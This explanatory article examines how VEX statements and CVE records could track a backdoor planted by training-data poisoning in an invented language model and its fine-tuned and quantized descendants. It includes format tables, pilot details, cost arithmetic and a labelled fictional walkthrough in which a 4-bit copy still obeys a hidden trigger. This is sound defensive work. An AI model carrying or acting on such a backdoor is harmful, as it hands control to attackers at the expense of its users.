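VEX began with a problem in ordinary software. A product often includes a library with a known flaw that nobody can exploit in that product. NTIA's *VEX one page summary*, from the US telecommunications agency, gives two possible reasons: the compiler may not load the flawed code, or another part of the software may block the attack. A VEX statement spares customers from having to investigate. It connects a product and a vulnerability with one of four statuses:

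- Not affected: users don't need to do anything about this vulnerability.
- Affected: users should act, and the statement recommends how.
- Fixed: this version contains a fix.
- Under investigation: the author doesn't know yet.

CISA's *Minimum Requirements for VEX* (2023) allows either the supplier or a third party to write a statement, and doesn't require the product to have a bill of materials. Four formats can be used for a VEX statement. OpenVEX is a small format for VEX alone. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), from the standards body OASIS, is for complete security advisories. CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0 can include the statement in a bill of materials or keep it separate.

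| | OpenVEX | CSAF | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not affected | `not_affected` | `known_not_affected` | `not_affected` | `doesNotAffect` |
| Affected | `affected` | `known_affected` | `exploitable` | `affects` |
| Fixed | `fixed` | `fixed` | `resolved` | `fixedIn` |
| Under investigation | `under_investigation` | `under_investigation` | `in_triage` | `underInvestigationFor` |
| Reason for "not affected" | `justification` or free text | A flag or free text | `justification`, with free text in `detail` | `justificationType` or free text |
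| How it names the product | Purl, CPE name or digest | An entry in a product list, which can include all three | A reference to a component in an inventory | A link to an element in the graph |

All four can therefore describe a model. A statement can identify pell's invented 4-bit file by its digest, whereas a CVE record has no dedicated field for one. But few suppliers publish such statements. OpenSSF's *Signal in the Noise* (2026) concedes that, even for ordinary software, VEX "feels more like a promise than a practice".

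### Standard justifications and a flaw in weights

OpenVEX, CSAF and SPDX share five standard justifications for "not affected", with small differences in spelling. The justifications were written with code in mind, and the last column of this table applies them to a backdoor in a model's weights.

| Justification | In ordinary software | For a backdoor in weights |
|---|---|---|
| `component_not_present` | The product doesn't include the flawed library | Valid only if the product has no descendant of the flawed model either |
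| `vulnerable_code_not_present` | The supplier left the flawed function out of the library | Not meaningful, since there is no separate function to leave out |
| `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | The product never calls the function | Valid for an adapter that the product includes but never loads; most models use nearly all their weights for every word |
| `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` | Attackers can't get their own data to the function | Valid if no outsider can get text to the model |
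| `inline_mitigations_already_exist` | Another part of the product blocks the attack | Valid if a filter catches every form of the trigger, which is hard to show |

The first justification, `component_not_present`, is the easiest to misuse. Tarnside Desk, the invented help-desk program, doesn't contain the file for Quillow-8B, so Tarnside could choose this justification in good faith. Its customers' scanners would then suppress the alert, even though the backdoor might still be in the fine-tune.

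The fourth holds up best, but it depends on how people use a model. Tarnside can't use it, because anyone can email a help desk. A clinic that ran the model only on notes typed by its own staff could use it, unless the trigger was something like a date, which can appear in a note without an attacker.

None of the five means "we tried the trigger and it didn't work", which is what the maker of a derivative will most often want to report. The maker can say so in the free text, but a scanner can't determine from that how many times they tried.

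A derivative can't inherit its parent's "not affected" status, because a backdoor may work only once someone has quantized the model. `requires_configuration`, one of nine justifications in CycloneDX's own list, suits such a backdoor. If Tarnside's fine-tune had one, Tarnside could truthfully use that justification to mark the 16-bit model "not affected", but pell's 4-bit copy would still be dangerous.

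### When "unknown" can be permanent

Under the CVE Program's rule 5.1.6, a CNA SHOULD change "unknown" to "affected" or "unaffected" within a reasonable time. The rule doesn't define "reasonable". A permanent "unknown" MAY be appropriate, for example if someone suspects that a product is affected but nobody has investigated it.

That exception fits many derivatives. The maker may have deleted the weights, or a provider may have retired a hosted model, so outsiders can no longer test it. Read literally, though, the exception would also let the CNA leave all 300 invented derivatives of Quillow-8B at "unknown" just because it hadn't tested them, even though anyone who knows the trigger can test a 4 GB file in an afternoon.

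VEX has no equivalent of a permanent "unknown". Its "under investigation" status implies somebody is working on the problem, which would mislead users of a model whose maker has disappeared. CVE's "unknown" status is more accurate for those models. A CNA can publish a record in which every product is "unknown", but rule 5.1.8 forbids one in which every product is "unaffected".

### Who can speak for a derivative

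Quillow Labs, the base model's developer, knows the most about the flaw and can tell others how to test for it. But it doesn't know how Tarnside's training changed the weights, so it can only mark the fine-tune "unknown" unless it tests that model itself.

Tarnside has the exact weights and the training data, so it is the best source on its own model, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer "not affected". It may not publish a statement, since CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) gives an upstream flaw as a common reason to publish one but leaves the decision to the business. A volunteer like pell has even less reason to respond.

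A hub such as Hugging Face hosts the model files and the tags that name each model's parent, so it could test hundreds of derivatives in one run if Quillow Labs shared the trigger. But it can't see private models, and it would be vouching for models it didn't make. The user knows whether outsiders can send text to the model and which filters are in place, but only for their own installation.

The maker of a derivative should normally determine its status, and a hub or CNA could step in if the maker doesn't answer. These parties may disagree, and VEX doesn't rank authors. If Quillow Labs called the fine-tune "affected" and Tarnside called it "not affected", customers would have to decide which to believe.

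### The Supplier ADP pilot

An Authorized Data Publisher (ADP), such as CISA, may add a block of data to a CVE record it doesn't own. In the CVE Program's 2026 pilot, a supplier that is also a CNA can add such a block to show how a flaw in an upstream product affects its own products. The program initially planned to select three to five suppliers, but *Supplier ADP (SADP) Pilot* lists six: HeroDevs, Microsoft, Red Hat, Oracle, Siemens and Cisco.

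After a test period, suppliers began adding data to the live CVE List on 1 April 2026, in a phase due to end on 31 July. A supplier could enter the status of its products directly or link to a VEX file elsewhere, although the program hadn't settled the format of the link. The CVE format has no field for why a product is unaffected.

The organisers hoped that scanners would use the data to drop false alarms, but whether scanners would do so and how to measure success were both listed as open questions. They expected that suppliers would sometimes disagree with the original record, because a flaw can matter less in one product than in another. But a supplier who disputes that the flaw exists has to use the normal dispute process.

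Siemens' *Missing Authentication Vulnerability in Node-RED on SIMATIC IoT2050 with Industrial OS* describes the scheme as "finally introduced" in April, as if it were permanent. Chemical Facility Security News' *Siemens S-ADP Announcement* (2026) quotes Siemens as expecting scanners to find more of its affected products. Siemens planned to later add products known to be unaffected, so its early data could reduce the number of affected products that scanners miss, but not the number of false alarms.

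The CVE Program planned to review the pilot from August and then decide whether to continue. It doesn't appear to have published a result by early December 2026. The pilot isn't on the agenda in the program's board minutes for 5 August, 19 August or 2 September.

The scheme's main limit for models is that only CNAs can take part. Tarnside would first have to become one, and pell almost certainly never will. The pilot also covers only products that "use or depend on" the upstream product. A full fine-tune doesn't depend on its parent, so Tarnside would have to argue that training from Quillow-8B counts as using it.

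### A list of derivatives or a rule for all descendants

A CNA could record the invented family by listing every affected derivative as a product or by stating a rule, such as "all descendants of this commit, unless shown otherwise".

A list of derivatives is precise and works in existing formats, but it leaves out private models and derivatives created later. Rule 4.5.3.1 recommends that CNAs update a record when important information changes, but rule 4.5.3.3 directs them to consider the burden of updates, so a CNA could reasonably stop adding small derivatives after a while. A general rule for derivatives covers new ones without an update, but it also covers those that no longer have the flaw until someone lists them as exceptions.

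No current format can express such a rule in a way that a scanner could apply:

- In a CVE record, a range or default status applies to versions of one product. A range of Git commits ends at the edge of the repository, and Tarnside's model is in another one.
- CSAF can group products, but the author has to list each member. Its links between products cover cases such as one product installed on another, not one trained from another.
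- OpenVEX and CycloneDX statements refer to particular products or components. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) allows an identifier for a whole product family, but a scanner would still need to know which models belong to the family.
- SPDX 3.0 comes closest, because one graph can contain both "Quillow-8B-Support is a descendant of Quillow-8B" and "this vulnerability affects Quillow-8B". A customer could write a query that combines them. The standard doesn't define whether a status passes from parent to child, so two tools could give different answers.

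The pilot tried out new fields by giving them names that start with `x_`, and the CVE Program could test a descendant rule in the same way. This field is invented:

```json
"x_descendantRule": {
  "root": "pkg:huggingface/quillow-labs/Quillow-8B@4b7e19c2d05fa8361e9b7c40d2f8a65b13ce907a",
  "relations": ["finetune", "adapter", "quantized", "merge"],
  "status": "unknown",
  "exceptThoseListed": true
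}
```

The status here is "unknown" because the CNA only suspects that the untested descendants are affected, which is the situation rule 5.1.6 describes. This status is useful only if scanners show "unknown" results prominently.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose 120 of the 300 invented derivatives still have the backdoor. The CNA finds 90 derivatives through their tags and tests them all. It finds the backdoor in 36 and lists the other 54 as unaffected. Another 60 are private models whose owners recorded the parent in their inventories, and 24 of these have the backdoor. Nobody recorded a parent for the remaining 150, and 60 of these have the backdoor.

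| | List | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives whose users get an alert | 36 | 96 |
| Alerts that are correct | 36 | 60 |
| False alarms | 0 | 36 |
| Backdoored derivatives missed | 84 | 60 |

The rule catches 24 more backdoored models and causes 36 false alarms. If a false alarm costs a user $600, about a day of someone's time, the false alarms cost $21,600 in total, or $900 for each extra model caught. The rule is therefore worthwhile if a miss costs more than $900 on average. In general, the break-even cost of a miss is

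*F* × (1 − *p*) / *p*,

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *p* is the share of the untested descendants that have the flaw. Here *p* is 40%. If it were only 4%, the break-even cost would be $14,400.

A clinic that leaked patients' records would probably lose more than either amount, which favours the rule for serious flaws. For minor flaws that fine-tuning usually removes, a list is better. The formula also leaves out the effect of false alarms on people's attention, which is hard to put in dollars. People who get many false alarms start to ignore them and then miss real ones.

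Neither design covers the 60 backdoored models with no recorded parent. A rule about descendants can identify a model as affected only if the user's inventory records its lineage correctly.

### Connecting inventories to vulnerability data

Software applying such a rule would have to keep inventories current and check them against new records and statements. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) built a system that does part of this. It extends CycloneDX 1.5 with fields that include a digest of the model, its training data and its quantization. Small programs inside the container record what an analysis loads as it runs, look up each software dependency in NVD and OSV by purl and CPE name, and link the results to the inventory with digests.

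The researchers tested the system in a simulated secure research environment, the kind of closed setting where scientists analyse medical records. The task was to predict cancer outcomes with XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees. They ran the task with dependencies logged by hand, with an ordinary software inventory, and with the full system. They report that 96.2% of the system's vulnerability matches were correct, that reproducibility was 98.7%, and that manual oversight fell by 63%.

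The 96.2% is a precision figure, so it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the system missed. The matches were for software packages, which already have usable names in those databases, so the test doesn't show that the system could find a flaw in weights. Radanliev and colleagues say the field is moving toward closer links with VEX and CSAF. Their examples of what those links would cover are frameworks, runtime libraries and acceleration software, which all surround the model. Their test design doesn't measure the accuracy of VEX statements.

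### A backdoor in Quillow-8B, from the record to the clinic

Suppose Quillow Labs discovers that someone planted the hidden phrase as a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Everything in this example is invented, including the ID, CVE-1900-0417. The CVE Program reserves the prefix CVE-1900 for examples and tests.

| Step | Can today's tools do it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the affected entry | Yes |
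| 2. Find the descendants | Partly: only those with a declared parent, or with weights or answers that someone can compare |
| 3. Test each derivative | Partly: Quillow Labs has to design the test |
| 4. Write the VEX statements | Yes |
| 5. Get the statements to the clinic | Partly: the clinic has to know where to look |
| 6. Match them to the clinic's file | No |

In the first step, the CNA lists the flawed commit. A search of Hugging Face's tags then finds both descendants, because Tarnside and pell each declared a parent. The CNA adds them as "unknown" until someone has tested them:

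```json
"affected": [
  {
    "vendor": "Quillow Labs",
    "product": "Quillow-8B",
    "packageURL": "pkg:huggingface/quillow-labs/Quillow-8B",
    "versions": [{
      "version": "4b7e19c2d05fa8361e9b7c40d2f8a65b13ce907a",
      "status": "affected"
    }],
    "defaultStatus": "unknown"
  },
  {
    "vendor": "Tarnside",
    "product": "Quillow-8B-Support",
    "packageURL": "pkg:huggingface/tarnside/Quillow-8B-Support",
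    "defaultStatus": "unknown"
  },
  {
    "vendor": "pell",
    "product": "Quillow-8B-Support-4bit",
    "packageURL": "pkg:huggingface/pell/Quillow-8B-Support-4bit",
    "defaultStatus": "unknown"
  }
]
```

The makers need the trigger to test their models, but publishing it would help attackers, so Quillow Labs sends it to Tarnside privately. Tarnside hides the phrase in 30,000 different emails, and its 16-bit model follows the operator's instructions every time. When all *n* independent attacks in a test fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here is 0.01%. An attacker who tried 100 times would have at most about a 1% chance of success. If Tarnside had tested only 300 emails, the limit would have been 1% per try, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries could have been as high as 63%.

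Pell doesn't reply, so Quillow Labs tests the 4-bit file itself. The backdoor works in 21 of 300 attempts, or 7%. The file can fail even though its parent passed, because rounding can cancel small changes made by fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.34, a 4-bit method with a scale of 0.1 would store both values as 3.

Tarnside and Quillow Labs each publish an OpenVEX document. These are the main parts, with shortened commits and digest:

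```json
{
  "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-1900-0417" },      // from Tarnside
  "products": [{ "@id": "pkg:huggingface/tarnside/Quillow-8B-Support@91d3f0..." }],
  "status": "not_affected",
  "impact_statement": "No successes in 30,000 attempts at 16 bits. Does not cover quantized copies."
}
{
  "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-1900-0417" },      // from Quillow Labs
  "products": [{
    "@id": "pkg:huggingface/pell/Quillow-8B-Support-4bit@c07a52...",
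    "hashes": { "sha-256": "58be19d4..." }
  }],
  "status": "affected",
  "action_statement": "Stop using this file. The 16-bit model passed the same test."
}
```

The CNA also updates the record, marking Tarnside's commit "unaffected" and pell's "affected". What the clinic's scanner reports then depends on the clinic's inventory and on what the scanner can match:

| Clinic's inventory | Scanner | Report on CVE-1900-0417 |
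|---|---|---|
| A 4 GB file and Wickload | Grype as it is today | Nothing |
| Pell's purl and commit | Grype as it is today | Nothing, because it doesn't cover model weights |
| Pell's purl and commit | One that matched Hugging Face purls | Affected |
| The file's digest | One that matched digests in VEX statements | Affected, with the advice to stop using the file |
| Pell's purl and both ancestors, if the CNA had missed pell's model | One that applied the descendant rule | Unknown: descends from an affected model |

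The first two rows show what the clinic would get today. A scanner normally uses VEX to correct a match it has already made, and here it has made none.

Even better scanners could give the wrong result if an inventory contains errors. If pell had copied Tarnside's inventory and left Tarnside's purl in it, a scanner that matched purls would apply Tarnside's "not affected" statement to the 4-bit file, and the clinic would seem to have evidence that its model was safe.
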